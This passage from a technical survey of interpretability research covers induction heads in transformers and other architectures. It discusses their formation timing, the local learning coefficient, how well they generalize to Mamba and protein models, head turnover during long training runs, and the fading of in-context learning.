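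A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. The unaltered models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Chen and colleagues removed a small share of the helpful examples for a short time, and the heads caught up. Throughout training, Wang and Murfet removed the training signal from the tokens most closely tied to induction, so the heads had little left to learn from. This is similar to reducing what Aoyama and colleagues call reliability, because copying would be wrong for many of the repetitions that still count. However, the pattern in χ also separates repeated pairs from word endings, so reweighting along it could change more than induction.

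### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages without deciding in advance which circuit to look for. Their approach, often called developmental interpretability, is to study how structure forms during training. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a given solution.

Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of its loss, and call their volume vol(ε). As Wang and Murfet define it, the coefficient λ is the number of times the volume halves when ε halves:

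λ = −log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero

In the simplest case, moving any of the d weights away from the solution raises the loss, and λ is d/2. If some changes to the weights cancel out, λ is smaller. The three-part circuit from the previous section has loss (1 − abc)²/2, which is zero whenever abc = 1. Two of the three strengths can therefore vary if the third is adjusted to keep the product at 1. Only one direction away from a solution raises the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 3/2. A low λ thus indicates a simple solution that doesn't need many weights to have precise values.

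Nobody can compute the volume directly for a language model, so researchers estimate it by nudging the weights at random within a region around the solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The definition assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss. They usually aren't in the middle of training, so estimates from those checkpoints have a weaker theoretical basis.

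The theory behind the coefficient also suggests why training might come in stages. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the cost of a region of weights is approximately

n × (loss) + λ × ln n

and the learner prefers the region with the lowest cost. Suppose a more complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a coefficient that is higher by 10. Its advantage in loss is worth 0.01n, and its extra complexity costs 10 ln n. The two are equal at about 9,100 examples, so the learner prefers the simple solution below that number and the complex one above it. The phase-transition theory of Lavie and colleagues involves a similar trade-off between fit and size of weights. Ordinary training follows gradients and isn't Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis.

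Hoogland and colleagues found that the coefficient divided the training of their two-layer language model into distinct periods, which coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour. Researchers can compute the coefficient without knowing about induction, which they can't do with the prefix-matching score. But the coefficient is a single number for the whole model, so it can indicate only that the model has moved to a more or less constrained solution. Researchers still have to look inside the model to find out what formed.

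Wang and Murfet also tested whether the coefficient can help control what a model learns. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested, using data that fit two rules equally well: checking the nesting, or just counting to see whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". Models trained on the original data judged such strings correctly 31% of the time on average. Wang and Murfet then added examples chosen to raise the coefficient of the nesting solution, and all 100 retrained models learned the counting rule, with an average accuracy of 0.4% on those strings.

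When they tried to push models the other way, they added examples meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. Accuracy rose to about 50%, but the examples actually lowered both coefficients, the nesting solution's more than the counting solution's. The theory describes very small changes in the data, and these changes may have been too large for it. It correctly predicted the direction of the effect on behaviour in both cases, but the mechanism in only one.

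### Foreseeing a circuit that nobody knows

The timing formula predicts when a circuit that researchers had already analyzed will form. They chose to measure the prefix-matching score because they knew what an induction head does, and they could fit the constant e^13.26 because they had observed the heads forming in 35 models. Chen and colleagues needed a measure of induction before they could ask which examples improved it. Wang and Murfet relied on earlier work that had identified the circuit and the corresponding pattern in the data.

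With that knowledge, a developer could estimate the onset before training, save extra checkpoints around it, and watch the heads' scores. Aoyama and colleagues found that the scores always improved before the model got better at completing repeated pairs, so the developer would have a little warning. The estimate might still be off severalfold for unusual settings, as it is for the 2022 models.

Researchers have no score to track for an unknown circuit. Parts of the formula might carry over, since Aoyama and Wilcox found that batch size also shifts when heads that track grammatical structure appear. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether other circuits depend on batch and context size in the same way, or are equally unaffected by model size. Even if they are similar in these ways, each circuit would have its own constant, and the only known way to measure it is to train models in which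 the circuit forms.

General measures don't have this limitation. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, first noticed the bump in the training loss of a two-layer model, and anyone plotting that loss could have seen it. The local learning coefficient may pick up changes that are too small or too specialised to show in the loss, and researchers have also looked for early signals in the activations of models with about a billion parameters. But the bump is visible only once the change is under way, and Hoogland and colleagues identified their stages by looking back over a completed run. To test whether such a measure can predict a change, someone would have to use it alone to announce that a new mechanism is about to form, then wait to see whether it does.

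## Does the same circuit form in larger models and other architectures?

Researchers have found heads that pass the induction test in transformers of many sizes, and a similar algorithm in some models that have no attention heads at all. Whether these count as "the same circuit" depends on what has to match. There are at least four possibilities:

- Behaviour: the model completes repeated random text.
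- Attention pattern: a head attends from a token to whatever followed that token's earlier occurrence.
- Algorithm: the model first records that A came before B, and later uses a second A to look up B.
- Arrangement of weights: a previous-token head writes that record, and an induction head in a later layer reads it through its keys.

Evidence that models share a behaviour, an attention pattern or weights doesn't establish that they share the other two. GPT-2 seems to have some induction heads that work with positions instead of tokens, so they share the behaviour and attention pattern of token-based heads but not their weights. Mamba has no attention heads, but it can still run the induction algorithm.

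Behaviour is the weakest evidence that two models share a circuit. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying from the context. These models repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length, while ordinary models got worse as the distance between the two copies grew. But at a length of 128, the models with the copying component had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, so better copying did not mean more induction heads.

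### The universality hypothesis

Chris Olah and others proposed in 2020 that different neural networks learn the same features and circuits, an idea interpretability researchers call the universality hypothesis. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out that whether this hypothesis holds affects how much of today's understanding will still be useful for future models. They distinguish several ways two models can differ, including training settings, size, architecture and type of data. They expect models to be neither identical inside nor completely different.

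Elhage and colleagues could read a circuit from the weights because their model was tiny. If other models don't form the same circuit, researchers can learn little from that work about the models people use, and they have to start again with each new one.

Partial universality would still help researchers. If models share only the algorithm, researchers know what to look for in a new model and can predict which texts it will copy from, but they still have to find the components that implement the algorithm. If models also share the arrangement of weights, researchers know where to look and what to change to alter the behaviour.

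### Larger transformers

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in all their models with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when the heads form. Both results are based on where heads attend. Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which supports the finding in models that Anthropic did not train.

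Ablation experiments also provide evidence from newer models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, on artificial sequences that they had to learn to predict from the context. Replacing the output of every induction head with zeros reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, so the drop didn't come from simply removing that many heads.

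This shows that the models depend on these heads, at least for this task. It doesn't show what information the heads use to find the right token, so it can't distinguish the standard circuit from one that passes positions. The 3-billion-parameter model may have used heads that fell just short of the threshold for induction heads, or a different mechanism.

*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) tests for induction without choosing heads in advance. It slightly perturbs the residual stream at a single token and measures how the effect spreads to other positions as it passes through the layers. In text made of repeated random tokens, a model that performs induction should develop a link between the two copies. The study found this link in Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. In all three, it built up gradually across the intermediate layers,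 though the specific layers differed between models.

"Gradually" here refers to depth in a finished model, so the result is compatible with a sudden change during training. It differs from the two-layer picture, in which one head in one layer makes the match. Several induction heads in successive layers could each add to the link, or earlier layers could prepare the information that a few heads need. Measurements of the whole residual stream can't distinguish these explanations, so the study shows that the three models share a behaviour and its rough location, but not that they share a circuit.

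The location of induction heads also changes with model size. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the layers in their two largest models. They describe three heads of their 40-layer model in detail. The head that copies literally is in layer 21, and the one that helps with translation is in layer 7. The paper lists the head that matches invented categories in layer 8 in a table but in layer 26 in the text.

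An induction head needs only one layer before it, so in a deep model it can form in any layer after the first. If it forms early, more layers remain to process its output, which Olsson and colleagues suspect happens in translation. The shift toward earlier layers is relative to the model's depth, since a head in the first half of a 40-layer model can still be much deeper than one in the last layer of a two-layer model.

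Size may not be the only reason for the shift. The full-scale models also had wider residual streams and included some "local" heads, which can read only a fixed number of preceding tokens. A local head can do the previous-token step, but it can't find a match outside its window. Researchers would need to compare models that differ only in size to isolate its effect.

### Transformers with altered components

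Some transformers use multi-head latent attention, a variant that saves memory by compressing the information for keys and values into one shared, shorter vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of one such model by where they attend in 50 short passages from simple children's stories. Previous-token heads appeared in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12.

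The two kinds of head are in the order that the standard circuit requires, but finding them by their attention doesn't show that the later heads use the output of the early ones. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient to put all the induction heads in one layer. This is possible, but the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models were also in one layer, without any compression. There are also only five heads, so the clustering could be particular to this model.

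Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with several alternatives, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This design can leave the attention heads unchanged, so everything an induction circuit needs is still available. That makes the circuit likely, but researchers still have to look for it. The next section includes a study that did so in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

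### Models without attention heads

A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with every token rather than looking back at earlier ones. Mamba, one of the best-known designs, also has a short convolution in each layer, which blends each position with the few before it. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, tested two-layer models on an induction benchmark with sequences of up to about a million tokens. The benchmark measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the models form the same circuit.

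Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a Pythia transformer with 160 million, both trained on the same text. They first used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features, each active on only a small part of the text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did.

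But the features that matched best were mostly simple ones, such as those for individual words or punctuation marks. Two models can share these and still combine them differently.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in Mamba using texts of the form A B … A. They replaced the model's internal activity, one path at a time, with its activity on a text that had a different token in place of B. If a path carries information about B, replacing its activity should make the model less likely to predict B after the second A. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most, followed by the state in layer 20, and the other layers hardly mattered. The information reached layer 17's state at the token after B, where the short convolution had combined A and B.

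Mamba writes its record one position later than a transformer's previous-token head, which writes at B. Wang and colleagues call this an "off-by-one" pattern and can't explain it. They still conclude that the two architectures run the same algorithm, since both combine neighbouring tokens, store the pair and look it up later. The tests support this for one size of Mamba, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how similar the two circuits are.

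*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It found that Mamba's state is similar at matching positions in repeated text, and that the model needs more context than a transformer before induction appears. However, the state is a running summary of the text, so identical passages will tend to produce similar states even if the model never uses the match to copy anything.

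### Same score, different mechanism

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared more architectures by training small models on a recall task. Each text lists keys with their values and then repeats one key as a query, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. In the main version, each text had 32 pairs.

To test how a model solves the task, they replaced the relevant key with a different one, so the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activity at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value (3 in the example) recovers the answer, the first layer must have recorded the key there for the second layer to find, which is how induction works. If restoring it at the query recovers the answer, the first layer has already done the whole lookup.

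These are the probabilities that the widest models gave to the right answer:

| Architecture | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
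| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute. It performs induction in two layers, as the transformer does, but uses a convolution in place of the previous-token head. DeltaNet does the whole lookup in its first layer, and so does Hyena when it succeeds. H3 barely learns the task. Arora and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this kind of direct lookup scales worse than induction in state-space models.

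Mamba relies on a short convolution inside its layers to include the previous token, although it appears at first to belong with DeltaNet. The convolution normally covers four positions. Mamba failed the task when Arora and colleagues reduced it to one, which excluded the previous token, but succeeded with two. The "smeared keys" of Olsson and colleagues also gave a one-layer transformer access to the previous token.

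In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to a useful degree, the convolution carried the key's information to the next key, one position after the value. This is the same off-by-one pattern in models trained on a different task. Arora and colleagues count it as induction because the model still stores an association and then retrieves it, even though one layer does both. If induction required the key's information to be stored at the value, only one of the ten would qualify.

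The mechanism an architecture learns depends on its training data as well as its components. In "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the model has to link "chicken" to "John", but the two words aren't adjacent, so fetching the previous token isn't enough. Arora and colleagues used a random grammar to build an artificial task with this property. Mamba learned the task even without short convolutions. Those versions recorded the key at the value's position and looked it up in the second layer, as a transformer does.

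These are small models trained on artificial tasks. Arora and colleagues note that other researchers have seen induction-like mechanisms in Mamba models trained on natural language. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced is one example. Larger hybrids that combine full attention with state-space layers could use either component for induction. This kind of intervention could show which one a model uses, while measuring its accuracy would not.

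### Proteins, DNA and speech

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and many proteins contain repeated segments. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two transformers trained on proteins, ESM-3 and ESM-C, complete these repeats. Unlike GPT-2, these models predict a hidden letter and can use the letters on both sides of it.

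In one example, a protein contains "SFYG_PFALG" and, further on, "SFYGVAFALG". ESM-3 has to fill in the blank with V, although mutation has made the next letter differ between the copies (P in the first, A in the second). It was right 99.8% of the time when the copies were identical segments in a random sequence, and 79% of the time on natural proteins with inexact copies like these.

Pomerants and colleagues found a circuit for the mutated repeats that used about 17% of the model's components and kept more than 85% of its performance. It also worked on exact repeats, whereas the circuits for exact repeats did not fully work on mutated ones. Of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads, 149 were consistently important:

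- 99 attend a fixed number of positions to the left or right.
- 43 favour particular amino acids.
- The remaining 7 are induction heads, in the middle and later layers.

The induction heads attend from the hidden letter to the letter in the same place in the other copy, and they are the first group of heads to raise the probability of the right answer. They can't match on the hidden letter, so the model has to identify the place from the surrounding letters. The heads that attend to fixed positions and MLP neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids both help with this. Many of these groups resemble the ones biologists use to align related proteins.

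The circuit in the protein models is an attention-based induction circuit, and the interventions give good evidence for both its attention pattern and its algorithm. Its parts are arranged differently from those in the two-layer language model, with more inputs and a much larger role for MLPs. The circuit is also relevant to how induction heads in large language models handle approximate matches. Olsson and colleagues could only propose that these heads apply the same operation to richer representations. In the protein models, one circuit handles both exact and approximate repeats, and some of the neurons that represent similarity can be identified.

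For DNA models, the evidence is only behavioural. Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. They gave it examples of a rule written in those letters, and it got better at applying the rule as the number of examples grew, much as language models do. An induction circuit might contribute to this, but so might another mechanism, possibly one that doesn't use attention, since Evo2 combines attention with convolutions.

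Breslow, Han and colleagues extended the comparison to eight kinds of data in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026). They encoded the same 100 rules for each model, such as reversing a string of eight binary digits. The model saw examples of a rule and had to apply it to a new string. As a control, they shuffled the example answers so that most no longer matched their questions. Models of language, DNA, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences did better with the correct pairings. A music model showed only a weak effect, and a chess model showed none.

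Breslow and colleagues distinguish this few-shot ability from the copying that induction heads do, so the results don't show that the six successful models have induction heads or that the chess model lacks them. A chess model could copy repeated moves perfectly and still fail to infer a rule about binary strings.

Some speech recognition systems feed representations of sound into a language model. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) links one such design to induction heads. It describes pairs of heads in the same layer whose combined attention concentrates on the sound of the word the model has just written. Each spoken word spans several representations, so these heads have more positions to attend to than they would in a written transcript.

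### The largest current models

The public evidence is less detailed for larger models. Researchers have read the full arrangement of weights only in very small attention-only models. The ablations in Qwen2.5 and similar models go up to 3 billion parameters. Measurements of where heads attend include larger models, such as Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023), Bansal and colleagues found heads in OPT-66B with high scores for both prefix matching and copying.

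Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can't measure prefix-matching scores in them. They can test whether such a model repeats a random string, but this reveals little about the number or importance of its induction heads, as the models with built-in copying show.

Many other large models have public weights, and the prefix-matching test needs only a few short texts and a record of where each head attends. The main obstacle to testing those models is the hardware needed to run them. Identifying the algorithm a model uses takes more work, because researchers have to alter its activity at many positions and layers and see which changes affect the answer.

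## Does the circuit stay the same after it forms?

Induction heads form early, so most of a model's training happens afterwards and could alter the circuit. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on only about 10 billion tokens, while Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B on more than 5 trillion.

A finding about the circuit can describe a head's location (head 15 in layer 7 is an induction head), a role (the model has heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence) or an algorithm (the model finds an earlier match and copies what came next). Whether the finding still holds as training continues depends on which of these it describes.

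### Screening every head at every checkpoint

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu reports ten checkpoints for each model, but the paper's limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

The test used 2,000 texts of 256 tokens. In each, a random pair A B appeared once among filler tokens, and A then appeared again. Xu measured each head's attention from the second A to B and divided it by the head's attention to other positions. A head counted as an induction head if this ratio, called its selectivity, was at least 50. If the attention to other positions is a simple average, a head can pass with about 16% of its attention on B.

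A separate measurement of selectivity for randomly chosen targets gives a noise level. In Pythia, the noise level stayed at about 2 throughout training, so one threshold works for all checkpoints. From step 5,000 onwards, 33 to 43 of Pythia's 128 heads were above the noise level, so the screen picks out only the strongest few.

Xu compared the heads that passed at two checkpoints using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose five heads pass early on, three pass at the end, and two of them are the same. There are six different heads, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. But two of the three final heads, or 67%, had already passed at the early checkpoint. The second figure is higher because it excludes the three early heads that later dropped out.

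| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 3.0 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Final induction heads | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| At least two-thirds of them pass by | 6 billion (2%) | 10 billion (0.3%) | 41 billion (0.8%) |
| All of them pass by | 80 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Overlap of first and final sets | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Head counts that fit this overlap | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 |

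With so few heads, one borderline case can change the overlap a lot. Pythia's L5H7 (layer 5, head 7, counting from zero) started with a selectivity of 164 and ended just below the threshold. If it had ended just above, the overlap would have been 3 of 6, or 0.5. Xu tried thresholds from 30 to 100 and found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5.

Other changes were too large to depend on the threshold. OLMoE's two strongest heads at the first checkpoint were L7H15, which fell from 165 to 3, and L6H1, which fell from 156 to 1. L9H8 rose from 25 to 165.

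Figures in Xu's paper imply that a head dropped out of OLMo's circuit later in training, although Xu describes OLMo as a model in which heads join and none leave. Three heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, but the final three didn't all pass until the last checkpoint, so at least one of the earlier three was a different head. Xu is right that heads joined, since L12H8 rose from 1 to 56. But the comparison's overlap of 1 in 3 means that it started with a single head, so only one could have left.

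The wide spacing of the checkpoints affects Pythia's result too. The main series jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, and Xu treats the later checkpoint as the time of formation. But in the separate noise check, one head already had a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. So the "first" set in the comparison may have changed since the heads formed.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and it covers only one training run of each model. Xu expects the particular heads that leave to differ between runs. The finding that membership changes is more reliable, since it appeared in some form in all three models. It also doesn't conflict with what Olsson and colleagues saw, because their small models stopped training long before most of this turnover. (The preprint wrongly describes the 2022 study as gradient-based attribution on models of up to 100 million parameters.)

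### What happens to the heads that leave

A head that fails the screen may still help with induction. Xu tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero and measuring how often the model's top prediction after the second A was still B. As a control, Xu zeroed randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The heads that left had taken on one of two new roles. Some had become attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second A to the first A instead of to B. The table shows the effect on accuracy in percentage points:

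| Heads removed | When the heads formed | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that left, all now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that left, now of both kinds | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L10H2 alone, now a sink | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: L6H1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
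| OLMoE: L3H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | not reported | −3.2 |

Removing the heads that became sinks had no more effect than removing random heads, so they had stopped contributing to induction. Induction still depended on L6H1, even though that head's induction selectivity had fallen to 1. It also depended on L3H15, which had never passed the induction screen. Removing random heads from the same layer as L3H15 caused a drop of only about 0.5 points. A screen based only on attention to B therefore misses some of the heads that induction depends on.

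According to Xu, L6H1 changed roles within the same circuit, because finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction. The standard circuit has no such step, because the previous-token head supplies what the induction head needs. The position-passing version does use duplicate-token heads, but OLMoE's rotary encoding keeps the necessary position information out of the residual stream. In Redwood's experiments on a two-layer model, heads that attend to copies of the current token added information to the induction heads' queries. The same could happen in OLMoE, since the layer order allows it: the duplicate-token heads are in layers 3, 6 and 7, and the final induction heads are in layers 5, 7, 9 and 12. Testing this would require tracing the path from a duplicate-token head to an induction head.

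All these effects were measured on a task that the models do badly. At the end of training, their top prediction was right only 4 to 5% of the time, perhaps because seeing a pair once in random text is poor evidence that it will appear again. Accuracy must have been above 10% when the heads formed, since removing some of them lowered it by more than 10 points. Xu concludes that the ability stays stable while the heads change, but on this test the ability got weaker.

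In OLMoE, removing the heads that left lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing the heads that joined lowered it by 4.3. These losses add up to more than the model's total accuracy, so the two groups must contribute to some of the same correct predictions, as the parts of one circuit would. Measuring how much each group contributes on its own would require a different test.

### Attention sinks spread later

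A head with nothing useful to read can attend to the first token, as induction heads do when they find no match. By the end of training, 58% of the heads in Pythia, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE were sinks by Xu's measure. No head in the first two layers was a sink at any checkpoint.

Unlike induction heads, heads that became sinks stayed sinks at every threshold Xu tested. Their number rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. The set of previous-token heads changed little in the two models without experts but changed more in OLMoE.

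Xu argues that induction heads and sinks form in two separate transitions. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of its heads until 264 billion. The corresponding figures for OLMoE are 20 and 419 billion. Sinks rose from 7% to 70% of OLMo's heads between neighbouring checkpoints, but increased more gradually in OLMoE.

Comparing when three induction heads form with when half of all heads become sinks exaggerates the gap. In OLMoE, 3.5% of heads were already sinks at the first checkpoint, when the induction heads were also present. Pythia reached three induction heads and 10% sinks at the same checkpoint. Sinks keep spreading long after induction heads form, but only OLMo's figures suggest that they also start much later. The paper is inconsistent about OLMo, since its text puts the first sink at 10 billion tokens but its tables show none up to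 52 billion.

Still, OLMo's results give researchers reason to be cautious about dating the phase change from attention patterns alone. Most of OLMo's heads changed between 117 and 264 billion tokens, but this change was the spread of attention sinks, long after induction heads had appeared.

### A signal that comes before selectivity

Xu also looked for an earlier sign that a head was about to start doing induction. The method collects a head's output at the second A in all 2,000 texts and measures how many directions the outputs vary in. If pᵢ is the share of the total that lies along direction i, the participation ratio is

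PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If a head writes along a single direction, its PR is 1. PR is 10 if the output is spread equally over ten directions, and about 1.4 if 90% lies along one direction and 10% along another. A head that copies a different random token in each text should have a high PR.

These are the values for L4H4, the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model:

| Training tokens | 0.13 billion | 0.54 billion | 1.07 billion | 6.3 billion | 300 billion |
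|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 2.6 | 27.4 | 13.2 | 48.1 | 28.3 |
| Induction selectivity | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 171.8 | 181.6 |

In L4H4, PR was already high at 0.54 billion tokens, before the head passed the selectivity threshold. Xu gives the lead as about twelvefold in tokens, but it could be as little as twofold, because the head could have passed the threshold at any time between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. Xu found a similar pattern in all ten final induction heads across the three models, with PR rising one or two checkpoints before the head passed the threshold.

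A high PR doesn't show what a head will go on to do. PR also rises in heads that become sinks, and some heads in the first two layers have a high PR without doing induction. Xu therefore combines PR with the selectivity screen, which requires knowing the attention pattern in advance. Researchers might use PR alone to find heads worth examining, but they would still have to work out what those heads do.

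### The heads change but the algorithm persists

Tigges had already found this kind of turnover in 2024, in Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head L4H6 began copying names at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that ability near the end of training, just as L11H0 got better at it. The model's performance on tasks that use these abilities stayed steady. Spare heads like the ones in the toy models could make it easier for one head to replace another, though Tigges does not identify the mechanism.

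To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges examined how the models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The finished 160-million-parameter model does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

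Tigges then tested each step at earlier checkpoints, starting when all the kinds of head involved had appeared. The score for a step was the harm from disrupting the relevant heads, divided by the harm from disrupting every head that could have supplied the same information. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. The same was true of larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters, although these also used duplicate-token heads in the first step, unlike the smallest model.

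This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, but the steps came from the finished model. With a score of 50%, another method could be operating alongside them, and the test would not identify it. The sentences are also simple enough for small models to complete, and all the models belong to one family. Tigges expects that trends might differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

Tigges also compared the full set of components that models used for each of four tasks across different checkpoints. These sets were generally more stable in larger models, but the sets used to choose a pronoun of the right gender could change considerably even late in training.

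Xu's 2026 study adds evidence about induction heads themselves, which are only part of the algorithm Tigges tested. It also covers models outside the Pythia family and training runs 10 to 17 times as long, and it shows what some heads became after they stopped being induction heads. But Xu did not test whether the later induction heads use the same internal steps as the earlier ones.

Developers can also change a head's location. *Depth growing* saves compute by starting with a shallow model and duplicating some of its layers during training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* traced the twelve strongest induction heads in a 3-billion-parameter model that grew from 4 layers to 36. Ten of the twelve descended from two heads that were already strong in the four-layer version. Adding layers disrupted prefix matching, but it soon recovered. The copies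 trained separately after duplication but kept their role in their new locations.

### When in-context learning fades

In all these language models, some heads continued to do induction. In other experiments, a model learned to use its context and later stopped.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on lists of images and labels. Each list ended with a new image and always included earlier images from the same class. Each class kept the same label throughout training, unlike in the clamping experiments described earlier, so a model could either copy the label of a matching image or memorise the label of every class.

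Two tests separated these strategies. One assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the model had to use the context. The other left any matching image out of the context, so the model had to use memory. A 12-layer transformer first got better at using the context, then gradually lost this ability as its memory improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the ability peaking and fading. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

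Making the models deeper did not prevent the fading. It was slower with more classes, and it came later when some classes were much more common than others, as words are in a language. A penalty on large weights stopped it for as long as the experiment ran. Penalising only the MLPs or the image encoder also helped, but penalising only attention did not. Because MLPs often store memorised information, Singh and colleagues suggest that memory and context use compete for room in the residual stream. They also suggest that memory eventually replaces context use because it can reach a slightly lower loss, since attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions.

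*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller model to find what had replaced induction. The model had two attention layers and no MLPs, and each list contained two image-label pairs. Its final strategy used both the context and memory. The right label still had to appear somewhere in the context, but the model chose it from memory, regardless of which image was next to it.

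Suppose that in training, class X always has label 24 and class Y always has label 25. The experimenters swap the labels in the context and ask about X. Early in training the model answers 25, which is X's label in the context. Later it answers 24, because it has memorised that label for X.

The second layer hardly changed during this switch, but heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Label positions then no longer carried information about the preceding image, so the second layer matched the query with the label itself. To check this explanation, Singh and colleagues combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints. Apart from the initial phase, the combined models reproduced the original sequence of strategies, including the period of in-context learning. When they kept the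 first layer fixed at one checkpoint, later changes in the second layer made little difference.

The induction heads stayed in the same positions and kept most of their weights, but they stopped doing induction because their input had changed. The two strategies partly cooperate because both use the second layer to copy a label from the context. According to Singh and colleagues, the final strategy helps build this shared part as it slowly develops, which allows in-context learning to appear sooner than it would on its own. The two strategies then compete because each needs the first layer to do something different.

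In-context learning persisted when the final image was an exact copy of one in the context rather than another image from the same class. This fits the idea that imperfect matching gives memory its advantage. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also reproduced the fading in a 12-layer model trained on images and labels, but found that models that duplicate or reuse layers kept more of their in-context learning ability.

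### Does anything similar happen in language models?

The closest known case concerns the ability to handle unfamiliar tokens. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) took sentences of the form "The (noun) is (adjective)" and replaced both words with random vectors, so a model could tell the noun from the adjective only by the sentence structure. To test whether it did, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity.

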